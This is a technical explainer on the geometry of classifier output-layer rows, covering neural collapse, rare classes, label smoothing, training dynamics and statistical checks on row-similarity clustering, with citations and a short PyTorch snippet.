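A similar constraint applies to each row separately. The rows sum to zero, so the cosines of one row with all the others must add up to −1. Suppose the row for one dog breed has a cosine of 0.2 with each of 100 other breeds. Those cosines add up to 20, so its cosines with the remaining 899 classes must add up to −21, an average of about −0.023. A slightly negative cosine between the poodle and teapot rows therefore doesn't show that the network treats the two classes as opposites.

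### Why similar classes end up equally far apart

The gradient from the previous section informally explains this, because the push on each wrong class's row is proportional to that class's probability. If the tiger row is closer to a leopard image's feature vector than the other wrong rows are, tiger has a higher probability and its row gets a stronger push. The pushes become equal only when all the wrong classes have the same probability.

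Fang, He and colleagues (2021) proved this for a simplified model in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. The model keeps the output layer and replaces the rest of the network with feature vectors that can take any values within a limit on their average squared length. The rows have a similar limit, which stands in for weight decay. With cross-entropy and equal class sizes, the rows form a simplex frame in every solution with the lowest possible loss, and each row points in the same direction as the features of its class.

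The images affect this model only indirectly, through the limit on the features' length. Real networks can't produce arbitrary features, but a large one can come close on its training images. The result also depends on limiting the square of the feature values. Fang and colleagues proved that if the model limits a different power, the solution no longer has this form.

In a fully collapsed network, all off-diagonal entries of the row similarity matrix are equal. Swapping the names of any two classes leaves the matrix unchanged, so no analysis of it could show which classes are alike. Papyan and colleagues similarly conclude that the network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another.

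### How close trained networks come

Complete collapse is a limit that real networks approach to different degrees. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs of collapse appear before the network reaches zero training error and strengthen gradually afterwards. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the rows became more similar in length, the cosines between them varied less, and the rows moved closer to the centred class means.

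These conditions favoured collapse. Training did not use the common practice of data augmentation, such as randomly cropping or flipping images, which would have made the training set harder to fit. It also continued after test accuracy had stopped improving. On ImageNet, the DenseNet's test accuracy fell from 65.0% at the first epoch with almost no training errors to 62.4% at the last epoch. Many of the networks that people want to interpret had more varied training images and stopped training earlier, so their rows probably deviate more from the collapsed geometry.

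The features of new images collapse less than those of the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the collapse on training data but found that it failed on test data for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Anyone claiming that rows match class means should therefore specify which images the means come from.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, plotted histograms of the row lengths, biases and cosines between rows for networks with various architectures and training sets. The biases were mostly small, the rows had similar lengths and the cosines clustered around −1/(K−1). With more classes, the cosine histograms had a longer positive tail, which they attribute to weak positive correlations between related classes, such as different breeds of dog.

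This is probably right, and we would expect centred rows to have a few clearly positive cosines balanced by many slightly negative ones. But rare classes, or too few dimensions for the number of classes, could produce a tail with the same shape. Knowing which class pairs are in the tail is therefore more important than knowing that the tail exists, and a histogram doesn't show the pairs.

There is also evidence that rows align with class means. Seddik and Tamaazousti (2022), in *Neural Networks Classify through the Class-Wise Means of Their Representations*, analysed the softmax layer mathematically and found that its rows tend towards the class means for specific choices of the activation function that produces the features. They tested this with a standard convolutional network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When someone adapts a network to new classes, starting each new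 row at its class mean makes the output layer train much faster, especially if the new images resemble the old ones.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, use a single number to measure how far a set of rows is from a simplex frame:

NC₂ = ‖ W Wᵀ / ‖W Wᵀ‖ − (I − 11ᵀ/K) / √(K−1) ‖

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of K ones, and the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A perfect simplex frame scores 0, and 1,000 random rows with 1,280 features score about 0.71. Ten perpendicular rows of equal length score 0.32, but centring them produces a perfect simplex frame. It is therefore best to centre the rows before computing the score. Centring matters even more for networks trained with AdamW, which can leave a large average row. The score measures the total deviation and doesn't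 show which classes are responsible.

### Rare classes

The simplex frame depends on equal class sizes. Fang and colleagues used their model to study the case where some classes have many images and others few. As the imbalance grows, the angles between the rows of the rare classes shrink. In their numerical solutions, the angles reach zero at a finite ratio of class sizes and these rows become identical, which they call minority collapse. They also proved that the differences between these rows vanish as the ratio goes to infinity.

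The gradient suggests why. If the rare classes have similar small probabilities, an image of a frequent class gives all their rows nearly the same update. Only the few images of the rare classes themselves move these rows apart, and weight decay keeps shrinking the differences.

Fang and colleagues then looked for the effect in real networks. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST into frequent and rare classes, keeping every image in the frequent classes and a random sample in the rare ones. In both VGG and ResNet, the average cosine between rare rows rose to 1 when the imbalance was large enough. For a ResNet18 with seven frequent classes and three rare ones, this took a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one image per rare class, and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, which leaves two. At less extreme ratios, the rare rows are already closer together than the frequent ones.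 In VGG, stronger weight decay also made the collapse happen earlier.

Row lengths also change. When the rare classes had no images, their rows were almost equal in length, with a relative variation of about 0.0001 or less. Rare rows can also be shorter than frequent rows. For example, with five frequent and five rare classes, if the rows sum to zero and the rare rows are identical, the average of the frequent rows is as long as a rare row. If the frequent rows also have equal lengths but different directions, each is longer than their average, and therefore longer than a rare row.

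When two classes have few training images, their rows can become nearly parallel for that reason alone. This is perhaps the artefact most likely to fool someone, because the result looks just like a superclass. For example, it could happen to pangolins and snow leopards in a collection of wildlife photographs with few of either. Someone could also mistake a real group for an artefact, since rare classes are sometimes related, as with several species from one remote island. Before interpreting a group of similar rows, it is worth checking whether its classes have unusually few images.

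Retraining with repeated copies of the rare images can help separate the two explanations. Fang and colleagues found that this widened the angles between the rows for rare classes. In one VGG network with a ratio of 1,000, it also raised accuracy on those classes from 20% to 57%. The largest number of copies they tried never gave the best accuracy.

*Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2025) found that NC3 also fails on long-tailed data, in which class sizes range from very large to very small. It measured a persistent angle between rows and class means, about as large for frequent classes as for rare ones. Penalizing this angle raised accuracy, while rewarding a larger angle lowered it. On such data a row is a poor substitute for its class mean. However, rotating all the rows together would create the same misalignment without changing any cosine between them, so the finding doesn't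 show that the row similarities are wrong.

Wang, Tong and colleagues proved that a network can't converge to a simplex frame if the average loss keeps differing between classes. Unequal class counts are the usual reason for such differences, but a class with many mislabelled images could have the same effect. Wang, Tong and colleagues adjusted the weight of each class during training to make the losses more equal, which brought the geometry closer to a simplex frame. On a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, the reweighting raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.9%. Two networks trained on the same images can therefore have different row geometries because their losses weight the classes differently.

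### Labels and biases

Ordinary training uses one-hot labels, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, studied how other label encodings affect the geometry. Like Fang and colleagues, they let the features vary freely, but they used squared error as the loss, so their results may not carry over exactly to cross-entropy.

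Even with one-hot labels and equal class sizes, the best row geometry depends on how strongly training penalizes the biases. If the penalty is zero or small, the rows form a simplex frame. As it grows beyond a threshold, they gradually become perpendicular. With ten classes, the cosine between every pair of rows rises from −0.111 to 0, although the classes haven't changed. Subtracting the mean row from every row removes this difference.

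Label smoothing, a common variation, moves a little of the target from the correct class to all the classes equally. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the correct class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. A leopard image has the same target for tiger as for fire engine, so smoothing adds no information about which classes are alike. One would therefore expect it to favour equal angles between the rows. Massion and colleagues say that NC2 has not yet been proved for smoothed labels in their setting, though earlier experiments with cross-entropy support it.

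Changing the labels can change what a row means. Rotating all the label vectors leaves the best features unchanged but rotates the rows, so NC3 fails. Each output then generally mixes several classes instead of having one row for leopard and another for tiger. A more likely case in practice is labels that give partial credit for similar classes, such as 0.1 for tiger on every leopard image. Similar rows for leopard and tiger would then be weak evidence about the images, because the labels already linked the two classes.

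### More classes than dimensions

A simplex frame of K rows needs K−1 dimensions, so 1,280 features have room for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but not for 21,000. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) works out the best arrangements for between d+2 and 2d classes, where d is the number of features. Its model again treats the features as free variables and assumes no relationships between classes. It also fixes all rows and feature vectors at length 1, leaves out biases and considers the limit in which the softmax becomes very sharp.

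In this range, the closest pair of rows can't have a cosine below 0, and the best arrangements reach 0. With 2d classes, the rows form an orthoplex, with two rows pointing in opposite directions along each of d perpendicular axes. With more than 2d classes, at least one pair must have a positive cosine. A network with 21,000 classes would need at least 10,500 features to avoid a positive cosine.

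With fewer than 2d classes, there are several best arrangements, and in some of them the rows look grouped by category. Six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, with cosines of −0.5 within each triangle and 0 between them. They can also form a tetrahedron of four rows and a separate pair of opposite rows. The sharpness of the softmax determines which arrangement has the lower loss. In either case, the row similarity matrix would show clear blocks, and someone could easily invent names for them. But the blocks come only from fitting six rows into four dimensions, and the loss in the model is the same whichever class goes in which block.

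How much overlap a lack of room forces on the rows is a separate question. For K rows of length 1 in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between different rows is at least

(K − d) / (d(K − 1))

With 21,000 classes and 1,280 features, the smallest possible root-mean-square cosine between different rows is 0.027, so a cosine of 0.4 between two classes would need another explanation. However, this minimum depends on the number of dimensions the rows actually use, which can be smaller than the number of features. If 1,000 rows lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, the minimum rises to 0.095, and cosines of 0.1 between unrelated classes are unremarkable.

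Research on language models offers an analogy. When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, and some connections between them exist only because of this overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these "interference weights" in very small networks, including one that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained the same network twice from different random seeds, the weights that served a purpose were positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training the interference weights became more structured but still did not match between the two networks. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary.

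Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the same problem in a trained one-layer model, which has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions to pass information between its parts. The largest weight from the token "IN" directly to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight slightly worsens the predictions whenever it has any effect. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size across the model, so discarding the small ones does not isolate the useful ones. Ranking weights by their effect on the predictions works better. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01.

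These weights connect features to other features or to outputs, whereas a row similarity compares two outputs. An image classifier with more features than classes is also much less crowded. The analogy still suggests that a large cosine may not be meaningful, and that similarities caused by crowding should often change with the random seed.

### Output layers that are never trained

If equal angles are good enough for classification, it should be possible to fix the rows in advance. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) did this in *Fix your classifier*, two years before neural collapse was described. They generated a random set of perpendicular rows of length 1, assigned one to each class and never changed them. They rescaled every feature vector to length 1 and trained the rest of the network as usual, along with the biases and a single number that scaled all the logits. The table compares the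 accuracy of these networks and ordinary ones.

| Network | Dataset | Learned rows | Fixed rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

The method also worked on ImageNet with networks that had 512 or 256 features for the 1,000 classes, too few for all the rows to be perpendicular to each other.

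In the networks with perpendicular rows, the row for leopard is exactly as far from the row for tiger as from the row for fire engine, yet accuracy is barely lower. A classifier doesn't need similar rows for similar classes, so high accuracy is no evidence that its rows reflect similarities between classes. On a much smaller scale, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu trained a network on three MNIST digits with its three output rows frozen in several arrangements, some clearly uneven, and test accuracy was about 99.5% each time. The arrangement did affect the network's confidence. Networks with uneven rows had a higher loss and were worse at recognising that pictures of clothing were not digits.

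Learned rows can contain relationships. Hoffer and colleagues showed that the rest of the network can adapt to arbitrary rows, but this is little evidence about how training arranges the rows when they can change. The positive tail in the histograms of Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu came from trained rows.

Fixing the rows also doesn't remove relationships between classes from the network as a whole. Suppose the rows for leopard, tiger and fire engine are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A leopard image with the feature vector (3, 1, 0) has a higher logit for tiger than for fire engine, even though the rows are perpendicular. The similarity between leopard and tiger is in the features, and the covariance-weighted measure from the previous section could detect it.

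Language modelling was an exception. Hoffer and colleagues got poor results with random perpendicular vectors for the roughly 33,000 words of a small text collection. Fixed vectors from word2vec, which gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts, did much better, though still somewhat worse than learned ones. They suspect that the output layer of a language model needs to reflect the relationships between words. But their model had only 512 dimensions, and words differ enormously in frequency, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of relatedness. They also warn that fixed perpendicular rows may fail for images if the classes are highly correlated, although fixed rows worked well on CIFAR-100, whose classes are grouped into superclasses of related classes.

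A network with fixed random rows is also a useful control. Its rows contain no learned information about the classes, so if a method for finding relationships between classes produces a convincing hierarchy from them, that hierarchy is an artifact of the method.

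## How relations between classes enter the rows during training

When training is free to change the rows, classes that share features influence each other from the first step. Each image moves row k by a multiple of (y_k − p_k) h. At the start, every probability p_k is close to 1/K. With equal class sizes, the average update of row k over the training images is therefore proportional to

μ_k − μ

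which is the centred class mean. If leopard and tiger images have similar feature vectors, as they often will even in an untrained network, their rows start moving in similar directions.

Later in training, once the network can tell cats from vehicles, most of its remaining errors on leopard images come from mistaking them for tigers, and correcting these errors pushes the leopard and tiger rows apart. So we expect related rows to become more similar early in training and less similar later.

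### A four-class example

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved a simple version of this process exactly. Their network has two weight matrices and no activation functions, so it computes W₂W₁x for an input x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two matrices is different because the gradient of each depends on the other. They wanted to explain how children learn about living things, so their network received an item, such as a canary, and predicted its properties. In a classifier, the properties are the input and the classes are the output, so W₂ is the output layer.

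Suppose there are four classes and three input features, and the correlations between them are proportional to these numbers:

| Class | Cat (+) or vehicle (−) | Spots (+) or stripes (−) | Ladder (+) or none (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tiger | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| fire engine | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| school bus | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the classes with a pattern over the features, and its singular value s measures its strength. Here the first mode separates cats from vehicles and has s = 2. The second separates leopard from tiger, the third separates fire engine from school bus, and both have s = √2, or about 1.41. No single class has a larger value for the first mode, so it is stronger only because all four classes contribute to it.

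Saxe and colleagues assume squared error, small starting weights, and input features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Each mode then grows independently of the others, and its learned strength at time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is its starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped, and the time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so strong modes are learned first.

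The solution also gives the cosines between rows. It makes W₂W₂ᵀ equal to U A Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the class patterns and A contains the learned strengths. With a₀ = 0.001, the four-class example develops as follows:

| Time (t/τ) | Cat–vehicle mode learned | Leopard–tiger mode learned | Cosine of leopard and tiger | Cosine of leopard and fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
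| 1 | 3% | 1% | 0.23 | −0.61 |
| 1.75 | 35% | 9% | 0.47 | −0.73 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 45% | 0.18 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | −0.16 | −0.42 |

The leopard and tiger rows are most alike when the network has learned that both are cats but little about how they differ. The cosine between them then falls because the network learns the difference. At the end of training, the leopard row is still closer to the tiger row than to the fire engine row, but by a smaller margin.

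Saxe and colleagues describe a related effect in which a network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls during training, because the network learns what animals have in common before it learns to separate birds from fish. A classifier halfway through training might similarly give tiger images a high leopard score.

They also generated data in which features pass down an evolutionary tree and occasionally mutate, and found that broader branches had larger singular values. Calculated as in the four-class example, a feature that splits 1,000 classes into two halves has a singular value of about 32, against 1.41 for one that separates a single pair, so the network would learn the first feature roughly 20 times faster. Modes with larger singular values are probably also more reproducible, which would fit the broad groups that Bersch and colleagues found across ten classifiers.

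The order in which groups of classes are learned depends on how many classes of each kind are in the dataset, as well as on how alike those classes are. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, warns that an apparent bias towards simple patterns may be a bias towards patterns that occur often in the data. Frequency fully explains the order in the four-class example. A dataset with 100 dog breeds and two horse breeds should therefore produce a dog group before a horse group, even if the horse breeds are as similar to each other as the dog breeds are.

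Depth also matters, because under the same assumptions a network with a single weight matrix learns every mode at the same relative speed. A new output layer trained alone on fixed features should therefore not learn broad groups first, unless the features that separate those groups also vary more.

Later work on linear networks supports the basic theory. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) trained a six-layer network and found that random batches slowed learning but did not change the order of the modes. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) showed that when the starting weights are very small, accuracy can rise, fall and recover as successive modes appear. But real classifiers are nonlinear, have correlated features and usually train with cross-entropy, so the theory gives reason to expect coarse-to-fine learning in them but does not prove it.

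### Broad groups come first in ImageNet classifiers

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, tested this order in standard networks. A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "bulldog". They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50, MobileNet-V3 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used the top of WordNet to sort the classes into three superclasses: 522 kinds of man-made object, 398 animals and 80 others. Training did not use the superclasses. They counted a prediction as correct if the predicted class was in the right superclass, such as "beagle" for an image of a poodle.

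The three groups are so large that assigning images to them at random, in proportion to their sizes, would be right about 44% of the time. Malashin and colleagues therefore made a control from three groups of the same sizes, made up of randomly chosen classes. Chance accuracy is the same for both sets of groups, so any difference between their results has to come from which classes WordNet puts together.

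ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet superclasses after 6 epochs (passes through the training images), and on the random superclasses after 64 epochs. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the WordNet superclasses, 87.6% on the random ones and 79% on the individual classes.

They repeated the test using only animal images and progressively narrower groups. This table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy:

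| Number of animal groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 46 |
| 4 | 13 | 105 |
| 8 | 25 | 114 |
| 18 | 48 | 114 |

We find this more convincing than the three-group result because the theory predicts that broad groups come first and that intermediate groups come next. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, whose superclasses are small and not always distinct (two of them contain vehicles, for example).

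Malashin and colleagues also tested two other explanations and found no support for either. One is that early layers, which tend to settle sooner, are enough to recognise superclasses. But classifiers fitted to intermediate layers were always less accurate than those fitted to the top layer, for both superclasses and classes. The other is that superclasses need only the coarse outlines of an image, which a network might learn first. When they blurred the images, they found no sign that networks relied more on coarse outlines early in training than at the end.

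These results concern the network's outputs. The researchers also measured how much the feature vectors of different classes overlapped, converted the overlap into a distance between classes, and correlated that distance with path length in WordNet. In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Before measuring overlap, the researchers compressed the features to ten dimensions with UMAP, which adjusts distances to the local density of the data, because distances between the original features did not show the classes separating during training as expected. The exact size of the correlation may therefore depend on UMAP.

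Malashin and colleagues examined the rows in only one part of their study. They trained a ResNet-152 under the conditions that Papyan and colleagues had used to produce neural collapse, then averaged the rows and the class means within each superclass. The averaged rows aligned with the averaged class means earlier in training than the individual rows did with the individual class means. This suggests that the animal rows, taken together, point towards animal features early in training. It does not show that the rows for leopard and tiger are similar, and the study did not compare the row similarity matrix with WordNet.

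Gradient measurements also provide some evidence. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) divided the differences between CIFAR-100 classes into 19 contrasts between superclasses and 80 within them. The share of the gradient going to contrasts within superclasses rose from 0.68 to 0.74 over 200 epochs. The theory predicts an increase, but this one is small.

### Measuring the rows during training

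In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2026) trained six networks from scratch for 400 epochs on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Two were standard convolutional networks, two were vision transformers, and two combined ideas from both. During training, Filus and Żarski computed the cosine between every pair of rows and compared the resulting matrix with WordNet.

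A class's average cosine with the 5% of classes most similar to it rose at first, peaked after about 15 epochs in the convolutional networks and 40 in the transformers, and then fell. Cosines with the least similar classes did the reverse. Both curves have the same shape as those in the four-class example.

Agreement with WordNet rose steeply for about 25 epochs, fell slightly and then levelled off. Accuracy kept improving substantially until between epochs 50 and 100, so the network continued to learn after its rows' agreement with WordNet had stopped rising. After five epochs, the similarity matrix of ResNet18 already had clear blocks for animals and objects, while the blocks for SwinV2, a transformer, were much fainter. By epoch 200 the two matrices looked much alike. The results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

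Filus and Żarski suggest two possible explanations for the decline. The networks may learn relations that WordNet leaves out, such as which objects appear together, or they may separate similar classes to avoid confusing them. The drop in the highest cosines supports the second explanation, though both could be true.

This is the most direct evidence that relations between classes enter the rows early, but the measure of agreement with WordNet is less convincing. The study measured agreement as the cosine between the two similarity matrices, after rescaling their entries to between 0 and 1. Because all the entries are positive, even unrelated matrices get a high score. Two matrices of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75, and the study's networks reached just over 0.8. The rise during training is more informative than the level, but a correlation,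 which subtracts the averages first, would have been easier to interpret.

The average cosine over all pairs of rows grew in the standard convolutional networks and fell in most of the others. Filus and Żarski attribute this to the architecture, but they trained with Adam, which can move the average row, and they don't mention centring. The average cosine of centred rows with equal lengths cannot change, so the growth probably reflects a vector shared by all the rows. Filus and Żarski also trained a vision transformer with a learning rate so high that the model hardly learned anything, and its average cosine followed nearly the same curve as that of a well-trained one. The average cosine is therefore a poor measure of class relationships.

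The transformers matched WordNet more closely than the convolutional networks did. The architecture may not be the reason, because only the transformers were trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels.

### Structure inside collapsed features

If training continues until the features collapse, the relations between classes should eventually disappear. But Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that much of this structure can survive for a long time. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. The features formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

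To measure this, they split each cluster in two without using the original labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the ten resulting groups. It assigned over 93% of test images to the correct original class, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The finer structure remained after 1,000 epochs. They found the groups using t-SNE, which can exaggerate clusters, but the accuracy on test images shows that these clusters were real.

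In this experiment, the merged class of airplanes and dogs has only one row, so the difference between airplanes and dogs can't appear as a difference between rows. In a more relevant experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two and trained on the 20 new labels. Early in training, the features formed ten clusters, one per original class. By the end, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to the other classes. The study did not measure the rows, but the rows of the two halves were probably closer too, since rows tend to follow class means. Two random halves of the same class are also more alike than any two real classes, so this is the easiest case in which to find such an effect.

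The original classes were harder to separate when their images were similar. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, while buses and trains formed separate groups. When they merged classes into superclasses at random instead, the original classes were much easier to separate. They judged separation from t-SNE plots, so this evidence is weaker than the CIFAR-10 result.

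The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and some combinations of learning rate and weight decay made it stronger. A later paper, *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025), helps explain why some variation remains. Wu and Mondelli studied a three-layer network, took the input data into account, and proved that the features of each class are nearly collapsed when the loss and its gradient are small. The remaining loss and gradient limit how far the features can be from collapse, so a network that stops with some loss left can keep some variation within its classes. The result does not cover similarities between different classes.

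### Which checkpoint to examine

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The right checkpoint for explaining a particular classifier is the one in use, even if its rows show little structure, because an earlier checkpoint has different rows and makes different mistakes. To learn how a kind of network relates classes, it is better to save several checkpoints and examine how the rows change.

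Checkpoints should be closer together at the start of training, because the rows change fastest then. For a run of 200 epochs, epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 would be a reasonable choice. The earliest checkpoints should be interpreted with some caution. Their rows still contain much of their random starting values, and they may distinguish animals from vehicles without yet showing which animals are alike.

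Picking the checkpoint that agrees best with WordNet and reporting that agreement overstates the result, because the best of eight noisy measurements will usually be too high. One solution is to choose the checkpoint using half of the classes and report the agreement for the other half. Another is to set a rule in advance, such as choosing the first checkpoint whose validation accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

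A network that has trained for longer may show less class structure because it has learned to separate similar classes, which lowers their cosines, and because neural collapse makes all the cosines more equal. Neither effect necessarily changes the order of the cosines. If the cosine of leopard and tiger falls from 0.40 to 0.04 and all the others shrink by the same factor, tiger is still the closest class to leopard, and a correlation with WordNet stays the same. However, differences this small are more easily hidden by leftover starting weights and other noise, so they should be checked in a second training run.

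When only the final weights are available, as with most downloaded models, the spread of the cosines between centred rows gives a rough idea of how far collapse has gone. For random rows with 1,280 features, the standard deviation of these cosines is about 0.028. A much smaller value suggests that training has made the angles nearly equal. The class means may then be worth examining too. In the ResNet-152 that Malashin and colleagues trained towards collapse, the class means still showed WordNet groups at the last epoch, although the groups had faded.

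### What to record about training

Two networks with the same architecture and accuracy can have different row similarities because of how they were trained. A report on a network's rows should therefore include at least the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Epoch and training accuracy | Similarities between related rows rise and then fall |
| Learning rate schedule | Agreement with WordNet can jump when the rate changes |
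| Optimiser and weight decay | They affect the average row and how much fine structure survives |
| Data augmentation | It can prevent the network from fitting every training image, and so prevent collapse |
| Class list and images per class | Large groups are learned sooner, and rare classes can have similar rows |
| Starting weights | A pretrained network may have learned the broad groups already |
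| Loss and label smoothing | They affect how strongly training evens out the wrong classes |

Label smoothing is easy to overlook because it is often one number in a configuration file. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) projected feature vectors onto the plane through the rows of three classes: tench (a fish) and two kinds of poodle. Without smoothing, the features varied gradually between the fish and the dogs, but this variation almost vanished with smoothing.

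*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputed that the information was lost. It found the relations between classes still visible in the predicted probabilities, averaged over the images of each class. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) found that smoothing moved the features of similar classes, such as miniature and standard poodles, further apart. These findings are compatible, since classes can move apart and still be each other's nearest neighbours. But they concern features and outputs. Training the same network with and without smoothing and comparing the centred rows would show what smoothing does to the rows.

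## Measuring similarity between rows and testing it against chance

Measuring the similarity between rows takes a few lines of code and no images. Most of the work is finding out which similarities would also appear in a matrix with no information about the classes.

### Building the row similarity matrix

For a ResNet-50 in PyTorch, whose output layer is called `fc`, these four lines are enough:

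```python
W = model.fc.weight.detach().double()  # 1,000 rows by 2,048 columns
W = W - W.mean(dim=0)                  # centre: subtract the average row
U = W / W.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)    # scale every row to length 1
C = U @ U.T                            # cosine of every pair of rows
```

Any projection onto the directions the features occupy goes after the second line. The matrix C is symmetric, so 1,000 classes give 499,500 distinct pairs. Bersch and colleagues computed such matrices for ten classifiers and averaged them in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

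Later calculations should leave out the diagonal, which holds the cosine of each row with itself. Suppose two unrelated matrices for ten classes both have ones on the diagonal and random values elsewhere, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With the diagonal included, their correlation is about 0.91.

The main alternatives to the cosine are Euclidean distance and correlation. If two rows have lengths r_i and r_j, their squared Euclidean distance is

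‖w_i − w_j‖² = r_i² + r_j² − 2 r_i r_j cos(w_i, w_j)

so it depends on the lengths as well as the angle. Two perpendicular rows of length 1 are 1.41 apart. Two rows with a cosine of 0.9 are 2.14 apart if one has length 1 and the other length 3. Rare classes can have short rows, so Euclidean distance may group them together for that reason alone.

A blog post, *Quantifying class relationships by training DNN classifiers*, goes through these choices for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It subtracts from each row the mean of that row's 2,048 weights, then divides by their standard deviation. The cosine between two rows scaled this way equals the Pearson correlation between the original rows. The rows most similar to Dungeness crab are those of the other crabs, followed by seafood, food in general, and then classes with no obvious connection.

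Subtracting each row's own mean is easy to confuse with centring because the code differs by one character (`dim=1` instead of `dim=0`). It doesn't remove a vector shared by all the rows unless that vector has the same value in every column, and unlike centring, it changes the predictions. With 2,048 columns, its effect on the cosines is often small, but centring the rows first is safer.

The post also compares cosine with Euclidean distance. Its normalisation gives every row the same length, √2047, so the squared distance is 2 × 2047 × (1 − cosine). The two measures rank the pairs identically, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The cosine of centred rows is a sensible default.

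### Why clustering always finds groups

If the classes are in alphabetical order, a heat map of C can look like noise even when there are strong groups. Hierarchical clustering is the usual way to find a better order. It starts with each class in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups until only one is left. For K classes this takes K − 1 joins, which form a binary tree.

This procedure produces a complete tree whether or not groups exist. In a perfect simplex frame, for example, all the rows are equally far apart, so rounding errors or the order of the classes decide which two join first. *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* (2019) makes the general point that obtaining a tree does not establish that the data have nested groups.

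*HCL-FF* (2026) builds a full binary tree from the normalised rows of a classifier and describes the tree as semantically meaningful. Many of its branches may be meaningful, but the tree's full binary shape is not evidence of this, because random rows would produce the same shape.

The heights of the joins are more informative than the shape of the tree. Random rows of length 1 with 2,048 columns are nearly all between 1.33 and 1.49 apart, so a join at a distance of 1.35 is weak evidence of a group. Heights also depend on the linkage rule, which defines the distance between two groups. Complete linkage uses the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other, while Ward's method uses the increase in within-group spread caused by merging them. The best check is therefore to run the same clustering on random rows and compare the heights.

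Another check is the cophenetic correlation. It is the correlation, across all pairs of classes, between their original distance and the height at which the tree first puts them in the same group. A low value means the tree distorts the original distances, so its branches shouldn't be interpreted.

Clustering is also unstable, because an early join is never undone. In *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025) randomize each join slightly, with closer groups more likely to join. Repeating the clustering many times this way shows which groups are stable. In an example with 30 points in two real groups, the two groups remained while the order of the joins inside them changed.

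The amount of randomness has to be much smaller for an output layer. At the setting in their example, a pair of rows with a cosine of 0.6 would be about 40 times as likely to join first as any particular unrelated pair. But 1,000 classes have almost 500,000 pairs, so one of the many unrelated pairs would nearly always join first.

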